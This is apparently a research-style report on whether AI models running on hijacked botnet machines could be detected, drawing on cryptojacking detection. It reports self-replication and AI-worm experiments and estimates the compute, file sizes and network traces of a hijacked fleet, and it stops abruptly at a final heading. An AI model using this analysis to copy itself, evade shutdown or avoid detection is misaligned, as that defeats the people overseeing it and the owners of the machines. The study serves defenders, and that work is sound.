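# What botnet and cryptojacking detection shows about finding AI work spread over hijacked machines

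## Botnets, cryptojacking and the question they help to answer

A botnet is a set of computers controlled over the internet by someone other than their owners. For more than twenty years, criminals have built botnets from office PCs, home routers, webcams and TV boxes, and used them to attack websites, relay other people's traffic and mine cryptocurrency. Security companies, universities and police have hunted botnets for about as long, and have published a good deal about how they found each one, how long it took and how much they missed. That record can help to answer a question that is still hypothetical: if an AI system, or people using one, ran AI models on thousands of hijacked machines, would anyone notice, and how soon?

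In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that within a year AI might be able to hijack the whole internet with "a persistent botnet". Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* reported this warning alongside the company's experiments of the following month. Describing those experiments in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) argued that small models may be months away from copying themselves between cheap household devices. Such malware could carry the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, from machine to machine. Anthropic has not yet seen a complete program of this kind in the wild, according to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's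 National Cyber Security Centre, told Global News that he detected some "vendor exaggeration".

Much of the disagreement is about computing power. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out that an AI spreading across the internet on a large scale would need advanced chips, which are scarce and subject to export restrictions. The idea of containing a rogue AI by denying it computing power relies on the same constraint. Such chips are mostly in data centers, whose operators can meter customers' use and cut them off. These controls don't cover a hijacked PC, and its owner, who could unplug it at any moment, has no reason to while unaware of the AI. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, said in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet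 takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that nobody can pull the plug on an AI running on rented hardware if the people paying for the machine don't know it is there. If hijacked machines can supply useful amounts of computation, which is a separate question, controls on data centers will work only to the extent that somebody finds the machines outside them.

Experts differ on whether anybody would notice an AI running on hijacked machines. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the AI safety group Palisade Research, told The Guardian that the world is nearing the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* repeats his remarks. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, thought that Palisade's tests would look far less frightening in a company network with even a medium level of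 monitoring. Both could be right, since a company with security staff may have that monitoring, while a household with a streaming box almost certainly does not.

### How a botnet works

A *fleet* is all the compromised machines that one operator, human or AI, controls and uses together. A *botnet* is a fleet that takes orders over the internet, whatever work it does. *Fleet* is the wider term because it also covers machines controlled by an AI that runs on them and might need no orders from outside.

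BADBOX 2.0, a botnet of cheap Android devices, spread in three ways, according to a bulletin from Claremont Graduate University in California (CGU, 2025). Some devices left the factory with the malicious software already installed. Some got it when their owners first switched them on, from a command server, which a botnet's operator uses to send orders. Others got it with an app from an unofficial marketplace. An owner whose device arrived infected has never seen it run uninfected, so if it has always been slow, the slowness doesn't look like a sign of a problem.

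Once infected, a machine typically contacts the command server at intervals, collects any waiting orders, does the work and reports back. One kind of work is relaying traffic for strangers. The Superbox, a streaming box sold through large American retailers for about $400, requires software that uses the owner's connection this way, according to security experts cited in Krebs on Security's *Is Your Android TV Streaming Box Part of a Botnet?* (2025), and the traffic often belongs to advertising fraud or account theft. A botnet shrinks unless its operator keeps recruiting, because owners reset machines or throw them away, manufacturers repair flaws, and rival operators compete for the same vulnerable devices. Botnets can still grow large. In March 2026 authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany disrupted four botnets that had compromised more than three million devices, as Krebs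 on Security (2026) reported, and one of them, Kimwolf, had infected over two million.

The way orders reach the machines in a botnet affects how easily defenders can find or stop it. Under central control, every machine reports to one command server or to a few. Defenders who find the server can list the machines that contact it, and if they seize it, those machines stop receiving orders. Defenders often also redirect the machines to a sinkhole, a server of their own, where they can count the infected machines as they report in and keep them cut off from the operator. A peer-to-peer botnet, such as the long-lived Sality, has no central command server. Each machine keeps a list of some others and passes orders along to them, so losing any one machine has little effect. Zhou and Freeman have a similar lack of a center in mind when they write that a self-copying AI would be hard to shut down.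 A peer-to-peer botnet can still be detected because its machines have to exchange messages, and an investigator who captures one of them may also obtain the addresses of the other machines on its list.

### Two uses for stolen computation

Cryptojacking is mining cryptocurrency on someone else's machine without permission. Currencies such as Bitcoin and Monero secure their shared ledgers by having computers compete to solve puzzles by trial and error, and they reward whoever solves the next one. Bitcoin's puzzles have become too hard for ordinary PCs. Monero's puzzle requires a lot of the kind of fast memory that consumer processors have. *Inadvertently Making Cyber Criminals Rich* (Bijmans, Booij and Doerr, 2019) gives this as one reason why criminals favour Monero. The other is that outsiders cannot view its transactions.

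A single hijacked PC would still wait a very long time for a win, so it joins a mining pool, a server that distributes mining work to many machines and shares the reward according to what each contributes. Miners commonly communicate with the pool in Stratum, a plain-text protocol. The miner identifies the account to credit, the pool sends a job, the miner returns its results, and the pool sends another job. The account is a weak spot for the criminal because the pool has to know whom to pay, and pools say they block an account once they have evidence that it serves a botnet. Some operators put their own server between the pool and the hijacked machines. *A Lightweight IoT Cryptojacking Detection Mechanism in Heterogeneous Smart Home Networks* (Tekiner, Acar and Uluagac) describes this arrangement for household devices, which individually earn too little to be worth an attacker's trouble.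 The command server takes jobs from the pool, distributes them to the compromised devices and collects the results.

Training an AI model means running it on an enormous quantity of text, measuring its errors and adjusting its weights slightly, over and over. When many chips share this job, they have to exchange their adjustments constantly, which is why companies train large models in data centers with very fast internal links. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. For each token, the unit of text a model reads and writes (somewhat shorter than a word on average), the machine works through the weights, or a large part of them. This takes enough memory to hold the weights, usually some gigabytes, but several machines can each hold a part. Anthropic's researchers got a model to run across fifteen television boxes, at well under a word a second. Inference is therefore the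 natural use for a fleet of scattered home machines, and training on them would be much harder.

### Where a fleet shows

The closest view is from the endpoint, a single device at the edge of a network, such as a PC, server, router or TV box. Security software on a PC can inspect files and running programs and measure how hard the processor is working. Tekiner and colleagues note that most household gadgets don't allow this, because only the manufacturer can program them to collect such measurements.

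They moved detection to the owner's network. All of a house's traffic passes through its router, so a detector there can watch every device without changing any of them. The method's weakness is that the router itself may be compromised. In August 2018, malware infected 200,000 MikroTik routers and inserted a mining script into the web pages that people using them visited. Bijmans and colleagues, who searched for cryptojacking by crawling websites, acknowledge that they could not detect this because the script did not come from any website.

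Internet providers, and the companies that run the backbone links between them, have less information about each machine but can watch far more machines. They rely heavily on flow records, usually in NetFlow or IPFIX format, which list who contacted whom, when, and how many bytes passed, without the content. Flow records cannot show what a machine computed, but together they can show that ten thousand households contacted the same obscure server. They can also correct conclusions drawn from other data. When Bijmans and colleagues compared their crawl with NetFlow data, they found that the mining service Coinhive had more installations than its competitor CoinImp, but CoinImp's servers handled significantly more traffic in the second half of 2018.

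The remaining place to look is the servers that the fleet contacts, which include the command server, the mining pool and, once defenders have intervened, the sinkhole. For AI work, they could also include public sites that host model weights. Whoever runs such a server can observe a large part of the fleet at once, which no household can do. But if a fleet carried its own weights and passed messages between its own machines, the operators of these servers would have very little to observe.

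### What "detected" can mean

Judging a detector requires two numbers. The detection rate is the share of real cases it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Bijmans and colleagues crawled 49 million domains, about a fifth of the internet, and found cryptojacking on 0.011% of them. At that rate, about 110 in a million websites would have it. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 99 of those 110, but it would also flag about 10,000 harmless sites, or about a hundred false alarms for every real case.

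Accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector classifies correctly, hides this. On the same million sites, a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.989% accurate. Tekiner and colleagues reached an accuracy of up to 99% in their experiments, but a provider cannot work out from that figure alone how many false alarms to expect among customers who are mostly not mining. Accuracy was lower for a miner limited to a tenth of the machine's capacity.

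Even a correct alarm is only a first step. "Detected" may refer to any of five events, which can happen months apart or not at all. Suppose a stranger's program runs at night on an office PC. Security software flags it, and the alert joins the day's other alerts. Somebody then has to examine the alert, and a household usually has nobody whose job that is. Whoever examines it has to recognise what the program is. This step could easily go wrong with AI, because a technician who finds an unknown program working the processor hard may assume it is a miner and delete it, which would clean the PC but leave the AI undiscovered.

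The next step is to link the machine to the rest of the fleet. This is fairly easy with mining. Bijmans and colleagues counted a group of websites as one campaign when they shared an identical feature, such as a payment key or a private server, more than five times. A miner can hardly do without a payment key, but a program that runs an AI model doesn't need one because it collects no payment.

Removal is the last step, and it can fail even when every earlier step has succeeded. In November, Google announced in *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) that it and its industry partners had dismantled a botnet that Videostrong, a manufacturer of TV boxes, had built and operated for profit. The botnet involved more than 1.3 million boxes, according to ChannelNews' *Google-Certified Android TV Boxes Hit By Malware As AI Worm Threat Emerges*. Some had passed Google's certification because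 the malicious parts arrived only after the owner had set up the box. The command servers are gone, but the malware is still on the boxes and can reinstall itself from a protected part of their storage.

### Why mining is the closest precedent

Many of the intrusions that defenders study end with a victim who notices locked files, an empty account or a website that is down. The operators of the four botnets of March 2026 launched hundreds of thousands of attacks, including some on internet addresses of the US Department of Defense, and that department's investigators carried out the seizures. Cryptojacking does less obvious harm, because the miner takes a little computation and electricity from each machine for as long as it can and leaves the owner's data alone. A fleet of hijacked machines running AI models would also take computation and electricity, quite possibly from the same badly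 protected devices, and no outside victim would raise the alarm unless the operator also used the fleet for attacks.

Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who co-authored a 2017 study of the Mirai botnet, gives another reason to take the old cases seriously. Mirai ran on many types of device, including home routers and cameras, but people had to adapt it to each new type of chip. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bailey suggested that AI might take over that work, though he did not find Anthropic's demonstration of it compelling. He suggested this could change the economics between attackers and defenders without producing a new kind of attack.

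There are two main reasons to doubt the comparison. First, AI work leaves different traces from mining. It needs neither a pool nor Stratum, but it may involve moving very large files of weights. Experts told Live Science that such transfers would probably look suspicious on a monitored company network (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*). Second, the record contains only what somebody found, which may be a small part of what existed. Bijmans and colleagues identified 204 cryptojacking campaigns, roughly ten times as many as earlier researchers had counted.

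## What a hijacked fleet could compute and what traces it would leave

How easily defenders could find a fleet running AI depends partly on how much work its machines can do and what that work requires of each one. In Anthropic's TV-box experiment, Zhou and Freeman ran Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B across fifteen off-brand Android boxes, the sort of device that botnets collect. The boxes cost about $55 each and together produced 0.39 tokens a second. Gemma is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights, and this version has 26 billion parameters, the individual numbers in the weights file.

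### What fits on a cheap box

Memory sets the first limit. A model's file size in bytes is roughly its number of parameters times the bits that store each one, divided by eight. Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits per parameter, and users often compress them to 4 bits, which lowers quality somewhat. At 4 bits, 26 billion parameters take up 13 GB. The boxes had between 1 and 4 GB of memory each, according to volny.centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, so none could hold the model alone. IT-Administrator's *Billighardware als KI-Brutstätte* explains that the researchers gave each box two of the model's layers, the successive stages through which every token passes. If they used 4 bits, each box held a little under 1 GB of weights.

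A model small enough for one such device is much weaker. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, put a model with 1 billion parameters on a small computer with 4 GB of memory that already ran part of his house. At 4 bits the file was 768 MB, about 50% larger than the simple formula gives, presumably because some parts of the model stay at higher precision. He gave the model three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules and converted "about a third" to 33, but then issued a command to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. One evening with one model is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to count every infected device as a capable AI.

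Speed is the other limit. At 0.39 tokens a second, a page of 500 words takes about half an hour. IT-Administrator reports that Anthropic's researchers consider this slow but sufficient for a model working on its own. That seems right for work without a deadline, but not for anything that requires a quick reaction, such as responding to a defender who has begun to disconnect machines.

### From fifteen boxes to two million

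Zhou and Freeman also estimated what a botnet the size of Kimwolf, which has two million devices, could do if it ran only this model. At fifteen boxes per copy, it could hold about 133,000 copies. They put the combined output at about 80,000 tokens a second, roughly that of 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-center chips.

At the measured 0.39 tokens a second, 133,000 copies would produce about 52,000 tokens a second. Reaching 80,000 would take 0.6 from each copy. The gap may come from how the boxes share the work. When a single text passes through fifteen boxes in turn, fourteen are idle at any moment. If the group handles several texts at once, a box can start on the next text as soon as it has passed on its part of the last one. This raises total output, although no single text is ready sooner. The researchers may have allowed for some of this, or for faster boxes, but that is a guess. The difference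 matters little here because, at the estimated 2,000 tokens a second per H100, 52,000 would equal 26 chips instead of 40, and volny.centrum.cz describes 40 as the most that such a fleet could supply.

Even 26 chips is a generous estimate, because it assumes that all two million boxes are switched on, that each has good links to fourteen others, and that their operator gives up whatever else the boxes were earning. The fleet would also waste a lot of electricity. If the work adds 5 watts to each box's consumption, the fleet uses an extra 10 megawatts, whereas 40 H100s use at most 28 kilowatts, or 700 watts each. A legitimate business would never accept this, but a botnet operator doesn't pay for the electricity.

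### Experiments with models that spread themselves

A criminal could install AI models on an existing botnet by ordinary means. Most recent research concerns a harder case, in which the model spreads itself. Zhou and Freeman concentrated on getting a model to run on unfamiliar hardware, which involves choosing software, finding compatible versions and fixing device-specific errors. They largely left out the break-in because earlier work had shown that small models can do it. Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware, which ranged from small Jetson Nano boards to Macs and servers.

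At the speed of TV boxes, the job would take Qwen 28 to 51 hours and Gemma 71 to 150 hours. Nairametrics' *Anthropic warns AI could self-replicate on smart TVs, ovens within months* (2026) reports that the researchers estimated one to two days for the spread to another host, with a baseline speed of about 0.3 tokens a second. At that speed, Qwen would write about 30,000 to 55,000 tokens in 28 to 51 hours if it spent all of that time writing. A PC that produces 30 tokens a second would write as many in 17 to 31 minutes. Defenders would therefore have less time to respond to a fleet of faster machines than to a fleet of TV boxes.

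By a rough calculation, growth from one copy to 133,000 takes about 17 doublings, or 17 to 34 days if each doubling takes one to two days and every attempt succeeds. Qwen's attempts succeeded 45% of the time at first. At that rate, if each existing copy makes one attempt per round, the same growth takes 32 rounds, or one to two months. Both estimates are optimistic for the worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer), because a model that needs fifteen machines has to capture all fifteen before the new copy can run, and because vulnerable machines become harder to find as their number falls. However, Qwen's success rate rose to between 61% and 84% when instances passed notes about their failures to the next generation. Advice from Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, made no measurable difference, which IT-Administrator attributes to small models often failing to ask the right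 questions.

To test the whole cycle, the researchers built a sealed network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and placed an AI agent on one of them. An agent here is a model connected to software that lets it carry out commands. The agent using the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, far too many for the imitation devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each target. No other open-weight model the researchers tested completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it.

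GLM-5.2 therefore did not copy itself, and no model small enough for the boxes did the job. The targets also had a debugging connection that required no password, so the researchers treat the result as an upper bound. But some of the real boxes in Kimwolf left the factory with the same connection open, according to volny.centrum.cz. A more serious obstacle is that the models that can do the task don't fit on the hardware. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

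Two earlier experiments used stronger machines. In May 2026 Palisade Research tested whether models could break into a vulnerable computer, copy a set of weights to it and start a working copy there. Qwen3.6-27B, running on a single A100 (an older Nvidia data-center chip), succeeded in 33% of attempts, while the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in only 6% to 19%. Two commercial models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, reached 81% and 33%, but they copied Qwen's weights because they have no access to their own. A successful copy could go on to attack another target. As Live Science noted, the researchers had instructed the models to replicate and had deliberately made the targets weak. The hardware also limits the result, because 27 billion parameters at 16 bits take up 54 GB, which fits on the larger version of the A100 but on hardly any home computer.

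The preprint that comes closest to a working fleet is *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, published in June by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues. They released a worm in an isolated test network of Linux and Windows machines and small connected devices. The worm ran an open-weight model on the computers it had captured, so it needed no account with an AI company and no paid computing power. It found a usable weakness about 80% of the time, exploited it in about 53% of those cases and copied itself after 88% of the successful exploits, with the help of some ready-made tools. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 37% for a complete attack. The researchers withheld operational details and the name of the model. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto who was not directly involved, called the work a "wake-up call" in Scientific American.

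The most useful detail for a defender is that the model ran only on captured machines with a graphics chip (GPU), a processor that does many calculations at once. One GPU was enough, and captured machines without one sent their requests to machines that had one. In a fleet arranged this way, a handful of strong computers can run the model for all the others, including cameras and thermostats, and those few computers show nearly all the load.

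### Gaming PCs and GPU servers

The TV boxes are among the weakest machines in botnets, so the same calculation gives a much higher speed for better hardware. Each token requires another pass through the weights, so a chip can't generate more tokens per second than its memory bandwidth divided by the number of bytes it must read per token. Suppose a mid-range gaming card reads 400 GB a second. A model with 9 billion parameters at 4 bits takes up about 5 GB, which gives a ceiling of 80 tokens a second. Real programs fall short of the ceiling, so 30 is a cautious assumption. Smol AI (2026) collected user reports of about 29 and 50 tokens a second on Apple computers, which are in the same range, though such figures vary a good deal with the model.

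A gaming PC is often off, and its owner would notice if a game ran badly. If the operator can use each PC for four hours a day, when it is on but nobody is playing, it averages 5 tokens a second over the whole day. At that rate, 16,000 PCs would match the published output of two million TV boxes, and 100,000 would produce 500,000 tokens a second. Each PC would run its own complete copy of a 9-billion-parameter model. Ordinary laptops may soon be worth counting too. Google's Gemma 4 12B runs on a laptop with 16 GB of memory and no separate graphics chip, and the newsletter *Newsroom Test* describes it as matching the 26-billion-parameter version that needed fifteen boxes.

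If one H100 produces 2,000 tokens a second from a small model, as the Anthropic comparison implies, then ten servers with four H100s each would match the output of the whole TV-box fleet.

| Fleet | Assumptions | Average output | Machines needed for 80,000 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million TV boxes | 15 boxes per copy; 0.39 tokens a second as measured, or 0.6 as the published total implies | 52,000 or 80,000 tokens a second | 2 million, at the higher speed |
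| 100,000 gaming PCs | One 9-billion-parameter copy each; 30 tokens a second for 4 hours a day | 500,000 tokens a second | 16,000 |
| 100 GPU servers | Four chips each; small model; 2,000 tokens a second per chip, day and night | 800,000 tokens a second | 10 |

These totals count only the text that the models write, but an agent mostly reads. Tom's Hardware's *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* describes a test by the Call Center Doctors, a consultancy. The firm rented a server with four H200s, which are H100s with more memory, and measured how fast it ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the firm's usual mix of coding work. The server wrote at most about 213 tokens a second, while the assumption in the table would give 8,000. Part of the difference must come from the model, which is presumably much larger than Gemma, judging by the hardware it needed. The rest comes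 from reading, because the firm's agents reread about 1,000 old tokens for every new one they wrote.

Rereading is a particular problem for weak machines. The consultancy's logs for 1 to 27 September record 2.03 million requests to a model, with 388.5 billion tokens read and 393 million written. On average, the model read about 190,000 tokens per request and wrote about 190. Programs avoid most of the repeated work by keeping the results of earlier reading in memory, but for a text that long the results can take up gigabytes, and a TV box with 1 to 4 GB has no room for them. A fleet of boxes could handle many short, separate jobs, such as writing messages or sorting through stolen files, but it would struggle with a long programming task, whatever its total output. Gaming PCs would do better, and a captured GPU server could do the same work it does for its owner.

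### Why one large model is hard to split between homes

An operator might prefer one very capable model to many weak ones, and could in principle split it over as many machines as necessary. Data centers do this routinely, but between homes the delay on each link slows the model down. Each token depends on the one before, so the model has to pass one token through all its layers in order before it can start on the next.

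The TV boxes were networked together, so the delays between them were probably negligible. At 0.39 tokens a second, each token took about 2.6 seconds. If the boxes had been in fifteen different homes, with a delay of 50 milliseconds on each link, network delays would have added three quarters of a second per token and reduced the speed to about 0.3 tokens a second. That slowdown is tolerable because the boxes are already so slow.

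With faster machines, the delay between them becomes the main limit on speed. At 4 bits per parameter, a model the size of GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, would take up 372 GB, or the memory of 31 gaming PCs with 12 GB free on each. The links between the PCs would add 1.55 seconds per token, limiting the model to about 0.65 tokens a second even if the PCs computed instantly. Each PC could generate 30 tokens a second by running a small model of its own. Running many texts through the chain at once would raise total output, but each text would still be generated just as slowly, which would hold back any plan that depends on a long line of reasoning.

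Home machines also disappear without notice. If each of the 31 PCs is available 90% of the time, independently of the others, all of them are available together only about 4% of the time. The operator would need spares for every part of the model. A spare that did not already hold the missing part would first have to download 12 GB, which takes 80 minutes from another home with an upload speed of 20 megabits a second. TV boxes are available more of the time because people tend to leave them plugged in. Fifteen boxes that are each available 99% of the time are all available together 86% of the time.

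Independent copies avoid nearly all of this. Each machine runs a complete small model on its own, so losing one machine loses only one copy. A hundred thousand copies of a weak model can try a hundred thousand things at once, or vote on an answer, but together they still aren't as capable as one strong model. An operator who also wanted a strong model would probably keep it on a few GPU servers and use the home machines for everything else, which is close to what the worm of Guan and colleagues did within a single network.

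### Why training is harder still

Training needs far more memory than inference. For each parameter, a common method stores the weight, its latest correction and running averages of past corrections, which together take about 16 bytes. A 9-billion-parameter model would need 144 GB, well beyond any gaming PC. A 1-billion-parameter model would need 16 GB, about the limit of a good gaming card.

The other obstacle is the constant exchange between machines. In the simplest arrangement, they average their corrections after every step, which processes one batch of text. A model with 1 billion parameters at 16 bits produces 2 GB of corrections per step. If a gaming PC took ten seconds to compute a step and uploaded at 20 megabits a second, each upload would take 800 seconds, so the PC would spend almost 99% of its time waiting.

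DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, greatly reduces this traffic by having each machine take hundreds of steps by itself before it exchanges the accumulated change with the others. With 500 steps between exchanges, the PC in the example computes for about 83 minutes and then uploads for 13. That is workable, but every machine still makes about fifteen exchanges a day, sending 30 GB and receiving 30 GB. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), Douillard and colleagues had machines exchange one portion of the model at a time, continue computing during the exchange and compress the numbers to 4 bits. For the same PC, 4-bit compression would cut the daily traffic to about 8 GB each way, and exchanging the model in portions would make the traffic steadier.

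The best-known training runs over the internet did not use home computers. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) describes how Prime Intellect, a company that develops distributed training, trained a 10-billion-parameter model across three continents on at most fourteen nodes at a time, each with eight H100s. The company's follow-up, *INTELLECT-2* (2025), is more relevant to a hijacked fleet because it used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever worked. Scattered machines generated the attempts, which is ordinary inference, and sent back text, while dedicated machines updated the weights. But the scattered machines had to download each new version of the model. With 32 billion parameters at 16 bits each, every update is 64 GB, which would be conspicuous if a household downloaded it every few hours.

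A fleet could make small changes to a finished model with far fewer resources than training a new one would take, since some methods train only a small set of added parameters and exchange tens of megabytes instead of gigabytes. Training a new, competitive model on hijacked home machines looks out of reach for now. An operator would need many GPU servers to train one.

### Traces of the three kinds of work

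A defender could most easily spot an independent copy when it arrives, because the machine has to receive a file of 5 GB or more. Downloads of that size are normal in a home where people stream films and download games, but uploads can be more telling. When one hijacked machine passes the model to another, a household's TV box or PC uploads several gigabytes, which such devices rarely do. Anthropic's researchers say internet providers could detect these transfers, as well as constant traffic between devices, and IT-Administrator adds that a worm becomes more visible the faster it spreads.

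Once the file is in place, the work produces very little network traffic. A token is about four bytes of text, so a PC that writes 30 tokens a second for four hours sends less than 2 MB a day. The activity is visible on the machine itself, where several gigabytes of memory stay occupied and the graphics chip runs under heavy load while nobody is using the computer. Drawing an extra 250 watts for four hours a day uses one kilowatt-hour daily, or about 30 a month, which an attentive owner might notice on the electricity bill. If the machine also answers requests from weaker ones, as in the worm experiment, it receives many small connections from devices that normally have no reason to contact it.

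A split model leaves almost the opposite pattern. With one text in progress, each of fifteen boxes works at most a fifteenth of the time, about 7%, so processor load and electricity use show little sign of it. The network traffic, however, never stops. If each layer passes on 4,000 numbers of two bytes each, every box sends 8 KB to the next one every 2.6 seconds, or about 270 MB a day. The tokens that the model reads add to this traffic, because they pass through the same boxes. In the call-center logs, the agents read about 36 tokens that were not already in memory for every token they wrote. At that ratio, the traffic could approach 10 GB a day if the boxes could read that fast.

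Distributed training is the easiest of the three to spot, because it keeps the graphics chip busy around the clock and moves gigabytes in both directions every day. The machines also have to exchange their results at about the same time, so an internet provider that serves several of them might see uploads start together from otherwise unrelated homes.

The table gives estimates for one machine in each case. The independent copy is a 9-billion-parameter model on a gaming PC that runs four hours a day. The split model is Gemma on fifteen TV boxes, running day and night on one text at a time. The training example is a 1-billion-parameter model on gaming PCs that exchange results every 500 steps. All values are order-of-magnitude estimates. The power figures assume that a busy TV box draws 5 extra watts and a busy gaming PC draws 250.

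| Trace | Independent copy | One model split over machines | Distributed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| File size | 5–7 GB, received once | About 0.9 GB per box, 13 GB in all | 2 GB at the start, plus a supply of training text |
| Memory held | 6–8 GB while the model is loaded | About 1 GB, on a device with 1–4 GB | About 16 GB |
| Processor load | Graphics chip near its maximum during work, idle otherwise | Up to 7% on average; more with several texts at once | Graphics chip near its maximum day and night |
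| Extra power | About 1 kWh a day | Up to 0.1 kWh a day | About 6 kWh a day |
| Bytes sent and received | The file once, then a few MB a day; several GB sent if the machine passes the model on | About 270 MB a day each way; up to 10 GB if the model reads a lot | About 30 GB a day each way; about 8 GB with 4-bit compression |
| Regularity | Irregular, depending on the tasks and on when the PC is free | A small message every 2.6 seconds between the same boxes | A burst about every hour and a half, at the same time on all machines; steadier if they exchange the model in portions |

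## Looking on the machine itself

A language model running on a hijacked PC needs a large file, occupies memory and keeps the processor busy, and other software on the PC can detect all three. Security companies have looked for cryptocurrency miners this way for years. Their methods range from a quick file scan to measurements inside the processor, and they generally try the least demanding ones first.

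### Recognising known miners

Antivirus software compares files with a list of signatures, which are patterns that identify particular malicious programs. The comparison is quick and seldom mistakes one program for another. It suits mining malware because criminals rarely write their own miners. According to *Malicious cryptocurrency miners* (2019), the main families of mining malware that attacked Windows and Linux machines from 2009 onward generally contained disguised copies of CPUminer, a free program. They fetched a configuration file from the command server and then contacted a pool using Stratum, so defenders had several fixed things to look for. More recently, another free miner, XMRig, was responsible for the vast majority of attacks that mined on graphics chips, according to *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024).

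Signatures need constant updating. *Web-based Cryptojacking in the Wild* (2018) found that the block lists browsers used against mining websites were ineffective, partly because they went out of date quickly. Coinhive, the best-known browser mining service, closed in 2019, but the problem remains because a signature can't match a program that nobody has examined yet.

A signature also can't show whether the owner agreed to the mining. The XMRig file on a hobbyist's PC may be identical to the one on a hijacked machine. NioGuard's *AntiCryptojacking Test July 2019* (2019) explains that many antivirus vendors therefore class miners as potentially unwanted software, a category for programs that some people install on purpose. Depending on its settings, a product may only warn about such programs or ignore them. The label "miner" can also mislead. For years, analysts dismissed StripedFly, a large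 piece of spying malware, as an ordinary miner.

### Watching what programs do

Security software can also record what a program does while it runs, such as which files it opens and whether it tampers with other programs. This uses more computing time than scanning files, and some harmless programs, such as installers and backup tools, behave like malware. Microsoft's *Hardware-based threat defense against increasingly complex cryptojackers* (2022) describes a miner that ran inside Notepad, a simple Windows text editor. Notepad's processor use jumped to the maximum and stayed there. Microsoft Defender Antivirus, which is built into Windows, blocked the program based on this and signs of tampering.

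In the first half of 2022, Microsoft detected miners on hundreds of thousands of devices every month. It also reported that miners misusing legitimate Windows programs appeared on more than 200,000 devices every day, which would add up to about 6 million a month if the devices were different each day. Either the two figures count different things, or Microsoft Defender kept finding miners on the same machines, which would mean that blocking a miner often failed to remove it. These results are valuable because they come from machines in use, but Microsoft sells security products and has an interest in reporting many detections. The counts also can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because they leave out every miner that Defender missed.

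Independent tests could supply that rate, but recent ones mostly cover malware in general. In AVLab's *Recent Results in March 2026* (2026), eleven products blocked an average of 100% of 334 samples. They stopped 81% at the web layer, as the files arrived from the internet, and only 3% once the malware was running. So the perfect score is weak evidence of how the products would do on a machine that was already infected when they were installed. Products also differ in how much they rely on detecting malware by its behaviour. In AVLab's *Recent Results in November 2025* (2025), two business products each blocked all 244 samples, but Emsisoft's stopped nearly 15% of them after they started running and ThreatDown's about 1%.

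Microsoft was among the top-rated vendors in AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Malware Protection Test March 2026* (2026). But *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test* explains that AV-Comparatives leaves potentially unwanted programs out of its samples, which may exclude many miners. *Cyberattacks ransomware and infostealers hijacking a Windows automation tool* (Selinger, 2026) describes a test by the institute AV-TEST that concentrated on ransomware and password-stealing malware. NioGuard tested products specifically against miners in 2019, but both the miners and the products have changed since.

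### What laboratory accuracy is worth

*CryptoGuard* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector on real miners in the laboratory. The detector monitors system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. A miner makes an unusual mix of these calls, and the mix changes little when the miner uses less of the processor. The researchers ran 123 samples of Linux mining malware, all collected in 2021, on virtual machines alongside common web servers and databases, and recorded five minutes of each run. One version of the detector flagged 95% of the readings from machines with a miner and 2.4% of those from machines without one.

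If ten of a company's 10,000 servers were mining, one round of checks at those rates would flag nine or ten miners and about 240 harmless machines. CryptoGuard therefore examines the individual programs on each suspicious machine for further evidence, such as a scheduled task that keeps restarting the program. The whole process takes about 85 seconds. Monitoring barely raised the processor use of a nearly idle machine, from 0.29% to 0.35%, but it raised that of busy server programs by about 11%, which an operator with thousands of busy servers might well object to.

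These detection rates would probably be lower for miners that were not in the training data. Park and colleagues trained the first stage on the opening 168 seconds of their recordings and tested it on the last 90 seconds of the same runs, so every miner in the test was also in the training data. In *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*, Chakravorty and Elsayed (2026) compared six common types of detector. Accuracy was above 99.5% when they divided one collection of attacks at random into training and test data, but fell to between 77% and 80% on a test set that included types of attack absent from the training data.

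The researchers had no public recordings of mining in the cloud, so they used two collections of general network attacks. Their figures are therefore much stronger evidence about how to test a detector than about miners. In one collection, the attacks came in consecutive blocks of time, so a detector could reach 99.996% accuracy largely by learning from the timestamps when the attacks took place. After the researchers removed the timestamps and similar clues, most of the detectors still found 97% of the attacks, but 57% of their alarms were false.

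### Measuring the load

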